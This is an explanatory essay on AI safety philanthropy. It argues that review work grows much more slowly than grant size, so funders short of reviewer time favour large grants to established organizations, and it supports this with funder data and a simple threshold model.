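# How the Fixed Cost of Reviewing Grants Steers AI Safety Funding Toward Large Grants to Established Organizations

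## How AI safety grants are made, and by whom

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether people misuse it or lose control of it. AI companies and governments employ some of the people who do this work. Much of the rest depends on philanthropic grants, which are sums that a foundation or donor gives for a stated purpose and does not expect back.

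A grant mainly pays for people's time. A small grant may support an independent researcher (a person doing AI safety research without an employer) for a few months, or fund a pilot project. EA Funds, which runs several funds that make small grants, wrote in the summer of 2026 that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. Larger grants cover the salaries and running costs of organizations such as policy think tanks, training programs and groups that test AI models for dangerous behavior.

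### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose three researchers want $300,000 to spend a year testing whether AI models deceive their users. They might answer a request for proposals (a funder's public notice of the kinds of projects it wants to support) or apply to a fund that takes applications all year. Either way, the proposal goes to a grantmaker, a person who finds, reviews and recommends grants for a funder.

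Much of what outsiders know about the next steps comes from *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), which Julian Hazell wrote after two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field. The grantmaker reads the proposal and investigates whether the work would reduce the risk if it succeeded and whether the applicants can carry it out. If the project looks worth funding, the grantmaker writes a recommendation. The project may change a good deal during this process. Hazell mentions asking for a budget that enlarges one part of the work and shrinks another, suggesting a hire the applicants hadn't considered, and holding back the second half of the money until they reach certain milestones.

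More senior people then approve or refuse the grant. At some funders that includes the chief executive, who has many other duties and knows far less about the subject, so a project that seems obviously good to a specialist may not seem so to the chief executive. Hazell says a big part of the job is explaining and defending good projects inside the organization. Someone also has to check the recipient's legal standing, draw up an agreement, send the money, and later collect the grantee's reports.

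The three researchers will need money again by the end of the year. If they go back to the same funder, they will be asking for a renewal, which is a further grant to an organization the funder has supported before. Repeated renewals can turn a very small project into an institution. In 2019 Coefficient Giving, then named Open Philanthropy, gave $250,000 to a summer program meant to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Some students ran it as a side project, with no permanent full-time staff, and its first cohort had five fellows. That program is now MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year. Hazell quotes the story from Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive. It shows how little evidence a funder may have when reviewing a first application, though funders naturally tell the stories that turned out well.

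### The funding bar

Funders turn down many projects that they think would do some good, because those projects fall below the funding bar, the lowest expected impact per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. Funders set a bar because money spent on one project can't go to another, perhaps a better one that comes along next year.

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the Coefficient team that Hazell had worked on, posted a call for job applicants, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, under the name lukeprog (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander replied with the names of five organizations, including MATS, that could put another $10 million to good use, and asked why Coefficient did not simply fund them. One of several possible reasons Muehlhauser gave was that an organization's extra spending might do good on balance and still fall short of Coefficient's bar "on the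 current margin", meaning for the next dollar rather than the average one.

Nobody can measure the impact per dollar of research that hasn't happened yet, so although the bar for funding is in principle a number, grantmakers and their superiors judge case by case whether a project meets it. They need some knowledge of the project to make that judgment.

### Waiting for proposals or going out to find them

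The three researchers brought their own idea to the funder. Reviewing proposals like theirs is called passive grantmaking. In active grantmaking, the funder decides what should exist and then finds a founder or grantee to build it. At Coefficient, according to Muehlhauser, staff identify a gap, look for a strong founder, and help that person start the project quickly and at an ambitious size. The wish list included a credible scorecard of AI companies and more outside auditors for AI systems.

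The two overlap in daily work. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient's technical team whom Hazell quotes, spends most of his time trying to attract better proposals, for example by writing requests for proposals or pitching research agendas to promising people. Hazell also guesses that about a third of the job at Coefficient was work other than grantmaking, such as advising grantees on strategy, writing memos and hiring.

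Coefficient has been moving toward active grantmaking. According to Muehlhauser, its staff expect powerful AI sooner than they used to and see critical gaps for which no good applications have come in. Strategy work and the search for founders take far more staff time per dollar granted than proposals or renewals do. To free people for this work, Coefficient closed its request for proposals in AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that apply to AI).

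EA Funds takes the opposite approach. Its managers argue that a funder who starts from a view of what should exist will find only ideas that someone is already aware of, and they expect a meaningful share of their best grants to go to projects they would never have thought to ask for. Both arguments seem partly right, and the field probably needs both approaches, but time a grantmaker spends on one is not available for the other.

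### The funders

Coefficient Giving, which grew out of the philanthropy of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press). Most of the money comes from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient's staff find and recommend the grants, and they increasingly do the same for other donors.

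Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on AI safety and runs its own AI program. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Scott Alexander, who is sometimes one of the fund's temporary reviewers, says they look into applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. Macroscopic Ventures and the Astralis Foundation, which Hazell was about to join, are smaller.

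The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, runs programs in life sciences, civil society and what it calls AI resilience. Only one of the resilience program's four areas is the safety of AI models, where the grants are meant for independent testing, industry standards and basic research. In June 2026, Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the resilience program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants.

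Other funds specialize in small grants. The best known was the Long-Term Future Fund, which made over 820 grants from 2017 on, totaling just under $35 million. It announced in the summer of 2026 that it was closing. EA Funds has set up the Transformative AI Fund to take over most of its niche. The new fund has a seed grant of about $1 million and a new full-time team, and its grants will typically stay below $150,000.

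### A few dozen reviewers and a growing pile of money

In March 2026 Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell calls this a low-confidence estimate that took 20 minutes, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Including program leaders, advisers and people in adjacent roles raises the estimate to perhaps 70 to 90. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Marcus Abramovitch used 50 as a working figure but suspected that the true count was a bit higher. Even if Hazell's estimate is off by a factor of two, very few people do this work.

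Hazell puts AI safety grants at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and expected more than a billion in 2026. Muehlhauser expected Coefficient alone to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money in AI grants that year, and more on behalf of dozens of other funders. If that $1 billion were split evenly among all of Hazell's 30 to 60 people, including those who work elsewhere, each would have to place between $17 million and $33 million a year. Muehlhauser's job advertisement said a new hire would likely move more than $30 million in the first year and plausibly more than $100 million. Both writers wanted more people to take up grantmaking, and some of their readers doubted that a lack of reviewer time was holding the money back. Whether or not those readers are right, the amount of money per person is unusually high unless Hazell's headcount is far too low.

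It may soon become more lopsided. The estimate that most people cite comes from Nan Ransohoff, in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, an essay of May 2026 by the head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. It predicts that wealth from AI will add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. The lower figure rests on three pools of money:

- the OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI, then worth about $220 billion
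- the 80% of their wealth that the seven founders of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have pledged to give away, about $90 billion
- the shares that Anthropic's employees were expected to put toward charity, with the company's matching gifts, about $60 billion

That makes $370 billion, and Ransohoff assumes that the owners want to spend 10% of it a year. For the upper figure, Ransohoff assumes that both companies double in value and that the owners want to spend 15% a year.

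Events since May have mostly supported the lower figure. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, compared with the $900 billion Ransohoff had used. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund and adds up to three shares for each one its employees have pledged. At $83 a share, the fund, the pledges and the match are worth roughly $136 billion, and the shares promised by the founders are worth another $112 billion. That makes about $248 billion from Anthropic, compared with Ransohoff's $150 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the recorded value of the foundation's stake at the end of 2025, which is lower than the value in Ransohoff's essay. Giving away ten percent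 of the combined total each year would come to a little over $41 billion.

It is much less certain that anyone will spend 10%. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that in earlier waves of new wealth, even the rich gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. The comparison is imperfect because that rate is for giving from private fortunes, while much of the AI money is already in a foundation or pledged. Still, 1.5% of the same total would be only about $6 billion a year. The founders' pledges are not legally binding. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and those who move them into donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that hold money until the donor picks a recipient) face no deadline for passing them on.

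Most of the money may also go to other causes. Pollard describes global poverty and animal charities preparing for the same windfall. The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025 and approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to December 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting. Those totals cover all of the foundation's work. But AI safety is a small field, so even a small share of the money would make a noticeable difference. A twentieth of Ransohoff's lower figure would be $1.85 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026.

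Ransohoff calculates that giving away $50 billion a year in grants averaging $1 million would mean reviewing 50,000 grants a year and hiring perhaps 5,000 more staff. Ransohoff expects grantmaking capacity to be the first thing to fall behind.

If reviewing a $20,000 grant takes about as much work as reviewing a $2 million one, a funder with more money than reviewer time can spend its budget only by making fewer, larger grants. The money will tend to go to organizations the funder already knows, because they take the least work to review. Independent researchers, new groups and small projects then lose out for reasons that have little to do with the merit of their work.

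## What it costs to review one grant

The review cost of a grant is all the work a funder does on one application, from the first reading to the last progress report. The fixed part is the work that does not grow with the size of the grant. AI safety funders rarely publish either figure. They more often publish how many people they employ, how many grants they make and how long applicants wait, so outsiders have to estimate the cost from those.

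### Judging the project

The first reading of an application takes little time, however much money the applicant wants. A request for $2 million may come with a longer budget and more attachments than a request for $20,000, but reviewers can often tell from a few pages that a project isn't a serious candidate. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, each temporary reviewer had well over 100 applications to assess. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, the blogger Zvi describes reading most of them once, looking at some of the linked documents, and going no further. Twelve reviewers also each attended three or four three-hour meetings to discuss the applications, for a total of 108 to 144 person-hours, or very roughly an hour per application.

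A figure from outside AI safety also suggests that early screening costs little. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* puts the cost of shortlisting a whole pool of research proposals at about $3,000 under the university's usual process. If that pool held about 200 applications, as a related test did, the cost was around $15 per application.

Applications that pass the first reading lead to calls. Coefficient, when it was called Open Philanthropy, usually started with a conversation of about an hour and might later ask for an informal description of a few pages. Zvi mostly spent 30 to 60 minutes on the phone even with the applicants who got the closest look. Checking a reference also takes as long for a $20,000 project as for a $2 million one, since the funder has to reach and question a former colleague either way. A large grant may pay for more people, but funders probably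 won't check references for all of them. One manager at EA Funds' infrastructure fund guessed that the fund consulted about three outsiders on each grant it approved, and those grants were mostly small.

Judging the plan and the people probably takes the most time, and it takes longer for larger grants. Helen Toner wrote in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, an account of how Open Philanthropy worked around 2016, that staff put more effort into investigating larger grants and were more willing to ask a lot of those applicants. That seems sensible, because a mistake with $2 million does more damage than one with a smaller sum, and a large grant often pays for several lines of work that each need a plan. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, found new organizations with substantial budgets particularly slow to evaluate. She wrote this in a comment on *Reflections on my time on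 the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023), a post by the fund's departing chair, Asya Bergal.

But Kagan found that grants with unfamiliar theories of change (accounts of how a project is supposed to do good) took just as long to review, and a grant of any size can have one. For every grant, someone has to judge the plan and the people, and find out whether another funder would pay for the work anyway. This may take days if the applicant is unknown and the idea is strange, even when the sum is small.

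### Writing it up and getting approval

The grantmaker then has to write the case for the grant. Toner explains that Open Philanthropy gave this job to its own staff so that applicants would not have to tailor long documents to each funder. This moves work from applicants to the funder, and much of that work is the same for a grant of any size. A bigger grant needs a longer discussion of its budget and risks, but not a longer explanation of what problem the project addresses and why it matters.

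The work of approving a grant does depend on its size, but it tends to rise in steps. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, some of its funds require an early write-up and senior staff's approval before the full investigation begins, while others require these only for especially large or complex grants. The grantmaker's manager and senior leadership often take one to two weeks to make the final decision. Some senior staff can also recommend grants from a small pool of money without the standard approval process. So a grant that crosses some threshold may need another document and another meeting, but adding $100,000 to a grant already well past the threshold may not add any approval work.

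Review time also depends on the reviewer's experience. At the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, most applications went to a single fund manager and then to the chair for a second look. abergal wrote that the chair's time per application was roughly inversely proportional to how long the first reviewer had been at the fund. Even a small grant therefore took more of the chair's time when the first reviewer was new.

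### Legal checks, payment and follow-up

After approval, the work depends much more on who receives the grant than on its size. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, the only typical legal check for a US charity is to confirm its status in the IRS database. That check takes no longer for a $2 million grant than for a $20,000 one.

A nonprofit in another country usually has to go through one of two procedures. An equivalency determination establishes that the organization is equivalent to a US public charity, while expenditure responsibility requires the funder to track how the recipient spends the money. Either one commonly takes 45 to 90 days and requires documents such as articles of incorporation, and the recipient may have to file formal reports afterwards. Coefficient also checks key staff and board members against US sanctions lists. Sometimes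 it can buy an existing equivalency certificate and skip most of the wait. Without one, a $20,000 grant to a small nonprofit in Kenya can easily involve more legal work than a $2 million grant to an American charity whose filings are in order.

Coefficient Giving publishes the median number of days from formal approval to payment. In 2024 it was 22 for US nonprofits, 40 for foreign nonprofits, 50 for US universities and 76 for foreign universities. The figures for 2023 were similar. Individuals also waited 22 days, so their grants don't seem to be slow to pay out, at least at Coefficient, despite the common view that they are slow to administer. But these figures measure waiting time, not hours of work, and much of the extra work for individuals comes later.

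Coefficient does not ask for formal written reports by default, but the law sometimes requires them, typically for grants that involve lobbying or that go to individuals, for-profit companies, or foreign organizations without US tax-exempt status. So a researcher with a $20,000 grant may have to send in a report that a US charity with a $2 million grant does not, and someone has to collect and file it. Some of this paperwork has little to do with judging the project. When the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds some of the money Coefficient gives away, requires reports on foreign grants, Coefficient's staff typically never see them.

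The cost of informal follow-up does rise somewhat with grant size. Coefficient's grantmakers commonly check in with grantees every six months, but they are more likely to skip these check-ins for small grants.

Funding individuals also costs more because each is a separate recipient. A charity that employs twenty researchers signs one agreement, has one bank account and keeps one set of books. Its managers handle the payroll and notice if someone stops working. A funder that supports the same twenty people directly has to handle twenty agreements and twenty payments, with no manager to help when a researcher runs into trouble.

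The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialized in such grants, had a version of this problem. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), which announced the fund's closure, says that a meaningful share of its most exciting grants were legally complex or risky for the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. Its examples of legally complex grants are those to individuals, for-profits and policy-related projects. Many of these grants took disproportionate time. Most of the fund's grants caused no such difficulty, so a grant to an individual does not always take that much time.

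Replying in July 2026 to the post Muehlhauser published as lukeprog, a commenter called Jay K argued that a grantmaking operation's legal risk and operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of grants, whatever their size. Jay K also sees hidden costs when the money goes to an individual or abroad, or when the funder attaches restrictions because it doesn't fully trust the recipient. Restrictions do create work. For example, a Coefficient grantee with restricted money left at the end of a project must return it or ask for an extension, and staff sometimes have to amend the agreement.

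Jay K gives no figures, but the claim fits Coefficient's legal procedures well, since none of the checks above depends on the size of the grant. The claim probably overstates the cost of handling later grants of the same kind, because a funder can reuse its contracts and forms. EA Funds expected each additional grant to cost less to handle than the average one.

### The applications that fail

A funder has to review applications before it knows which ones it will reject, so the review cost per grant should include the cost of reviewing rejected applications. If the funder accepts one application in five, it pays for five reviews per grant.

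Acceptance rates vary a lot. According to abergal, the Long-Term Future Fund received 211 applications in 2020 and funded 34, or about six applications per grant. In the year to March 2023 it funded 263 of 878, or just over three applications per grant. Other open calls have been much more selective. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from the grants program of Scott Alexander's blog, reports 654 applications and 42 grants, or nearly 16 applications per grant. The program funds many subjects besides AI. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that in a round that finished in July 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new AI safety program, funded 33 projects out of 581, or almost 18 applications per grant. The average grant in that round was only about $30,000.

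Most rejections cost much less than a full review, so multiplying the cost of a successful application by 16 or 18 would give too high a figure. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) allows a better calculation. The request for proposals, aimed at organizations that help people move into high-impact careers, drew 474 applications, of which 111 went on to a more detailed second stage. One Coefficient fund awarded 28 grants, and other funds expected to make up to 16 more, for a total of at most 44.

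That is about 11 first readings and two and a half detailed reviews for every grant. Coefficient did not publish how many hours these took. If, for illustration, a first reading took half an hour and a detailed review took ten more hours, the whole call would take 1,347 hours, or about 31 per grant, although a successful application would take only ten and a half. Reviewers would spend about two-thirds of the total time on rejected applications. Roughly four-fifths of that share would go to the 67 applicants rejected after a detailed review, and the rest to the 363 rejected after a first reading.

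Funders therefore save a good deal by stopping early. Coefficient Giving gets an early opinion from senior staff partly to avoid wasting everyone's time. It reports that over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants are eventually paid, so its legal work is almost never wasted. When an investigation fails late, the applicant has lost time too, and some teams have been willing to pay for that time. Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy* generally allowed up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours an applicant had spent and up to $250 for each further hour. An applicant who had spent 20 hours could therefore receive up to $5,000, a quarter of a $20,000 grant.

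Rejected applications probably add more to the work of making a small grant than a large one. A program that offers $20,000 to anyone with a good idea has to read what everyone sends. The Astralis Foundation doesn't take unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic Ventures, whose grants start at $100,000, doesn't respond to most proposals, according to Manifund. Both mostly look for their own grantees. They presumably investigate some candidates they don't fund, but they choose whom to investigate and don't have hundreds of strangers' applications to read.

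### How much of the cost is fixed

Coefficient now estimates that a typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, it also estimated one to three months, but only 2 to 10 hours for the applicant. It said then that an investigation could take a week or less if the grant was small or urgent, or if staff already knew the organization well, and six to nine months or more if the grant was large or complicated. The estimate of applicants' hours might have risen because grants got larger, the process became more demanding, or the earlier estimate was too low.

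Nine months is about 40 times as long as a week, while the largest grant in Manifund's summary of Coefficient's AI work, at $160 million, is more than 13,000 times the smallest, at $12,000. These durations don't measure the hours Coefficient's own staff worked, but even if ten times as many people worked on the biggest grants, effort would grow far more slowly than grant size.

EA Funds estimated that processing about 120 grants a year cost about $90,000 in staff time, or $750 per grant. A rough estimate in the same discussion valued the time of the fund managers, who judge the applications, at $500 to $1,000 per person for each recommended grant, or $2,000 to $4,000 for a typical team of four. The total is $2,750 to $4,750 per grant, although the managers were donating their time. These figures are several years old, and in the year to March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund alone made more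 than twice as many grants as the 120 in the estimate.

More recent figures suggest a higher cost. Good Ventures' *EA Funds* (2025) records two grants totaling $602,000 for EA Funds' operating expenses, mainly the salaries of staff who work on operations and grant logistics. That would cover about 800 grants at $750 each, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 a year through 2024. The comparison is loose because EA Funds also runs other funds and the money may have had to last more than a year.

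Lightcone Commons, which several funders have used since the summer of 2026 to share one application process, charges a 5% fee on top of grants, according to Manifund. The organization gets 3% and the people who evaluate the applications get 2%. The evaluators' share would be $400 on a $20,000 grant and $40,000 on a $2 million one. But a percentage fee is a way of sharing out costs, and the larger grant is unlikely to take a hundred times as much work to evaluate. Lightcone also lowers the fee for funders who move large amounts.

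Some evidence suggests that review time rises in proportion to grant size instead of being largely fixed. A manager at EA Funds' infrastructure fund guessed, without checking, that the fund spent roughly one hour for every $10,000 it granted. At that rate, a $20,000 grant would take 2 hours and a $2 million grant would take 200. But the grants this manager had worked on ranged only from about $5,000 to $400,000, and managers at the fund also thought that they granted somewhat fewer dollars per hour of work on small grants than on large ones.

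A comparison between funders is harder to reconcile with the idea of a fixed cost. The table shows staff time per grant, using Manifund's counts and assuming a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year. Schmidt Sciences is Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation. Manifund runs an online platform for public funding proposals, and BlueDot Impact is a training organization that began making grants on a large scale in 2026.

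| Funder | Average grant | Staff hours per grant made |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1.8 million | about 580 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $370,000 | about 130 |
| Manifund | $42,000 | about 25 |
| BlueDot Impact | $7,000 | about 1 |

By these figures, staff time rises almost in proportion to grant size, and faster than that between BlueDot and Coefficient. But they don't measure review alone. Coefficient's total of 75 staff includes a share of those in operations, communications and partnerships, and its grantmakers also develop strategy and look for founders. It may also have employed fewer people in 2025, when it made the grants. Manifund's two staff members leave most of the judging to donors and to regrantors, who give out a budget at their own discretion. BlueDot made about 1,250 grants in the first ten months of 2026, which seems too many for the equivalent of one person to have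 handled along with the rejections.

Even with those corrections, the small funders clearly spend far less time on each grant than Coefficient does. A $20,000 grant doesn't have to take weeks to review, but it will if a funder puts it through a process it designed for much larger grants.

Comparing grants at a single funder better isolates the effect of size. BlueDot's Rapid Grants offer up to $20,000, with a form that takes about 15 minutes and an average decision time of five days. Its two programs with a $200,000 ceiling have forms that take about 45 minutes, and decisions take 12 days on average in one and about four weeks in the other. The ceiling is ten times as high, but the form takes only three times as long and the wait is roughly two and a half to six times as long.

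That pattern and Coefficient's range of investigation times suggest that "fixed" is a useful exaggeration. Contracts and payments cost nearly the same for a grant of any size, and legal checks may cost more for a small grant than for a large one, but investigation and approval take longer for larger grants. If a funder uses the same process for every grant, a $2 million grant will usually take more work than a $20,000 grant to a similar recipient, perhaps several times as much, but far less than a hundred times as much.

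## Why a fixed cost per grant favours large grants

Because review work grows much more slowly than grant size, an hour spent reviewing a large grant allocates far more money than an hour spent reviewing a small one. This matters a lot to a funder whose reviewers are busy all year while money goes unspent, but hardly at all to one with reviewers to spare.

In a comment on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a July 2023 post by the grant-funded researcher johnswentworth, Stephen McAleese wrote that a limit on how many grants a funder can process each year "incentivizes making a small number of large grants", which benefits large existing organizations. An organization might therefore get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual could get $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, since both grants probably take similar administrative effort and funders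 are more likely to trust a well-known organization.

*EA is vetting-constrained*, an older essay about effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), had called on funders to scale up their vetting so that they could support more new organizations. In December 2021, a commenter called Khorton responded to a payout report by Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021), *EA Infrastructure Fund*, by suggesting that EA Funds might stop making grants below $5,000 because its managers could do more valuable things with the time. Michael Aird, who co-wrote the report, thought the loss of efficiency was only moderate because small grants were often quick to evaluate. He and Khorton disagreed mainly about how long a small review takes and what else the reviewer could do with the time.

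### The smallest grant worth reviewing

A little algebra shows how those quantities fit together. The model is the author's own simplification, and no funder appears to use it. It has six terms:

- h is the number of hours the funder spends on an application, on average, including the ones it rejects.
- w is the value of a reviewer hour, meaning the good the funder forgoes by not spending that hour on the best alternative. It is not the reviewer's wage.
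- p is the share of reviewed applications that the funder accepts.
- s is the size of the grant in dollars.
- v is the good that an accepted grant does per dollar.
- m is the good that a dollar does if the funder keeps it for later.

Good has no natural unit, so we define one unit as the good a kept dollar does at the start. Then m is 1, a project with a v of 10 does ten times as much good per dollar as keeping the money, and w can be read roughly as a dollar amount.

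When the funder reviews an application, there is a chance p that s dollars will leave its account and do v each instead of m. The expected gain is p(v − m)s, and the review costs wh. Reviewing pays only if

p(v − m)s > wh

and the smallest grant worth reviewing is therefore

s* = wh / (p(v − m))

Longer reviews and more valuable reviewer time raise this threshold, while better projects and a higher acceptance rate lower it. The ratio h/p is the reviewer time per grant made, including time spent on rejected applications. If each review takes two hours, the funder spends six hours per grant when it accepts one application in three, but 36 hours when it accepts one in 18, which is about the rate in grantmaking.ai's July round. An open call can therefore have a high threshold even when each review is short.

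The term m is easy to forget. In Scott Alexander's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* (2022), people at big foundations report that a lack of good opportunities limits them more than a lack of money. Alexander's best guess is that these foundations set a high bar, fund everything above it, and keep the rest of their money in the hope that better charities appear. If he is right, the money they keep still does some good, so a grant should be credited only with the good it does beyond that.

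Zach Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, also subtracts the good the money would otherwise have done. Finding a $1 million project at ten times the bar creates $9 million of value, because the money would otherwise have done $1 million worth of good. Getting one at 1.5 times the bar funded creates $500,000. In the model, the minimum size worth reviewing is therefore one-eighteenth as large for the better project.

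The threshold exists only because part of the review cost is fixed. If review time rose in proportion to grant size, s would cancel out of the inequality, and the size of the grant would not affect whether a project was worth reviewing.

### Ten grantmakers with $100 million

Suppose a funder employs ten grantmakers who each work 1,800 hours a year. If a third of that time goes to other work, as Hazell guessed, each has 1,200 hours for reviewing, or 12,000 hours across the team. If an application takes 40 hours on average and the funder accepts one in three, the team can review 300 applications and make 100 grants a year.

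To spend $100 million on a hundred grants, the funder needs an average grant of $1 million. If its budget rises to $300 million and nothing else changes, the average has to rise to $3 million, even if nobody on the team prefers large organizations. The funder can still make some small grants, but each one uses up one of the hundred. If half of the grants were for $50,000, the other half would have to average $1.95 million to spend the original $100 million.

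The next table compares a $50,000 grant with a $1 million grant, assuming the funder accepts one in three applications of either size. The last column gives the gain per dollar, v − m, that each grant needs to do as much good per reviewer hour as the $1 million grant.

| Grant | Hours per review | Dollars granted per reviewer hour | Gain per dollar needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40 | about $8,300 | 1 |
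| $50,000 | 40 | about $420 | 20 |
| $50,000 | 10 | about $1,700 | 5 |
| $50,000 | 2 | about $8,300 | 1 |

If both grants take the same time to review, the small one has to achieve 20 times the large one's gain per dollar over keeping the money to justify that time equally well. If kept money does almost nothing, the small project has to be about 20 times as good per dollar as the large one. If the large grant does twice as much per dollar as kept money, the small one has to do 21 times as much as kept money, which makes it about ten times as good as the large one. A good project may not meet either requirement.

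With a two-hour review, the small grant only has to achieve as much per dollar as the large one. The ten-hour row is probably closer to what happens at a funder that adjusts its review effort to the size of the grant.

The table assumes that a two-hour review picks projects as well as a 40-hour one. Whether it does depends on the reviewer. Alexander had 656 applications to judge in a month or two and recruited specialists to help. The five biology advisers' opinions correlated with each other at 0.55, while Alexander's uninformed guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15. Agreement among the advisers doesn't prove they were right, but the gap suggests that a quick look by a non-specialist can miss most of what a specialist would notice. A short review may therefore save hours but lower v.

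Applicants can get over the threshold by asking for more at once. Replacing four $25,000 requests with one for $100,000 saves three reviews. Khorton wanted people to apply for the next few steps of a project in a single application. The infrastructure fund already asked on its application page for as few applications as possible, with new projects applying every two to six months and established organizations once a year.

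Favouring large grants also takes away the chance to stop early. Daniel and colleagues recount that the infrastructure fund gave two filmmakers $25,000 toward a planned $80,000 documentary series so that it could see some of the work before deciding about the rest. Aird defended small grants on similar grounds, since a pilot lets people find out whether they are suited to more ambitious work. The v of a small grant should include the value of this information, which may be most of what the grant buys but is also the hardest part for a reviewer to estimate.

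### What an hour of review is worth

In the lukeprog post, Muehlhauser gives a figure of $30 million for a new grantmaker's first year, which offers a rough idea of what a reviewer's time might be worth. Spread over 1,200 review hours, that is $25,000 an hour, far above a reviewer's wage and the same rate as for the hypothetical ten-person team with $300 million. The more optimistic figure of $100 million gives about $83,000 an hour.

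These figures are for money moved, and w includes only the good that moving it adds. Muehlhauser claims that without the extra grantmaker the millions would usually sit in an account "for another year", so the hire adds the benefit of spending the money sooner. If a year's delay reduces the good the money could do by 10%, the hour is worth about $2,500. It would be worth only $100 if the reduction were 0.4%. People who expect powerful AI within a few years would probably expect a reduction well above 10%.

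The estimate comes from a hiring advertisement, which is an optimistic source, and colleagues would have made some of the new hire's best grants anyway. But even if the estimate is several times too high, a grantmaker's hour is still worth more than the salary paid for it.

More money with the same staff raises w, because each hour of reviewing can release more of it. Suppose the ten-person team's grants do twice as much good per dollar as kept money. An hour of reviewing then yields a gain of about $8,300 with a $100 million budget and $25,000 with a $300 million budget. For a small project that would do ten times as much good per dollar as kept money and needs the full 40-hour review, the smallest grant worth reviewing rises from about $111,000 to about $333,000. A $150,000 request for the same project would therefore be worth reviewing under the old budget but not under the new one.

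A growing fortune probably also lowers m, since the last dollar of a larger fortune does less good. A lower m makes every grant more worthwhile, but it helps large, fairly good projects more than small, excellent ones. If m falls by half in the $300 million case, the threshold for the small project rises again, to about $474,000. As kept money loses value, the funder has more reason to weigh the good done per hour more heavily relative to the good done per dollar.

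The effect weakens if large grantees run out of good uses for the money. Suppose the average grant triples in size, but the good it does per dollar falls from 2 to 1.5 times that of money the funder keeps. The value of an hour then rises by only half, to $12,500. If the multiple falls to 1⅓, the value of an hour doesn't rise at all. Muehlhauser told Alexander that some organizations could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's bar, so at least a few large grantees may already be near that point.

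#### Are reviewers really that busy?

Marcus Abramovitch tried to check the claim of a shortage by estimating how much there is to review. Extrapolating from earlier counts, Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety, or 28 for each of roughly 50 grantmakers. If an average organization has ten people, that is about three organizations per grantmaker. At the 120 hours per grant in the example above, reviewing three grants would take 360 hours, less than a third of the 1,200 available. The load might be even lighter, because many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and don't need grants.

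A Coefficient grantmaker who comments as cb replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that a better comparison would count everyone who could work in the field if funded. Abramovitch was not persuaded, because on some views that would include nearly all of humanity.

Abramovitch seems right that 50 people should be able to review the existing organizations once a year. If they are still short of time, other work must be using it. That work could be reviewing applications from newcomers, advising grantees, or active grantmaking. Muehlhauser expected active grantmaking and strategy to take up much of the new hires' time.

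The value of a reviewer hour then depends heavily on how well active grantmaking works. If a grantmaker can spend 400 hours creating a $1 million project at ten times the bar, the gain is $22,500 an hour. Reviewing $1 million proposals at 1.5 times the bar, for 40 hours each and with one in three accepted, gains only about $4,200 an hour. But if only one in ten attempts to create a project succeeds, the gain from creating projects falls to $2,250 an hour, and reviewing proposals is the better use of the grantmaker's time.

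Nobody has published the success rate, though Muehlhauser reports "strong success" so far. In a July 2026 comment on the lukeprog post, Aaron Scher thought that Coefficient had plenty of money but too few obviously strong applicants, so the case for hiring more grantmakers depended on whether active grantmaking works. Scher expected it to be very hard and hadn't seen evidence that would justify confidence in it. The infrastructure fund's managers were more optimistic in 2021. They were short of time, but suspected that they could do the most good with an extra hour by soliciting better applications, and that more time on the current ones would add much less.

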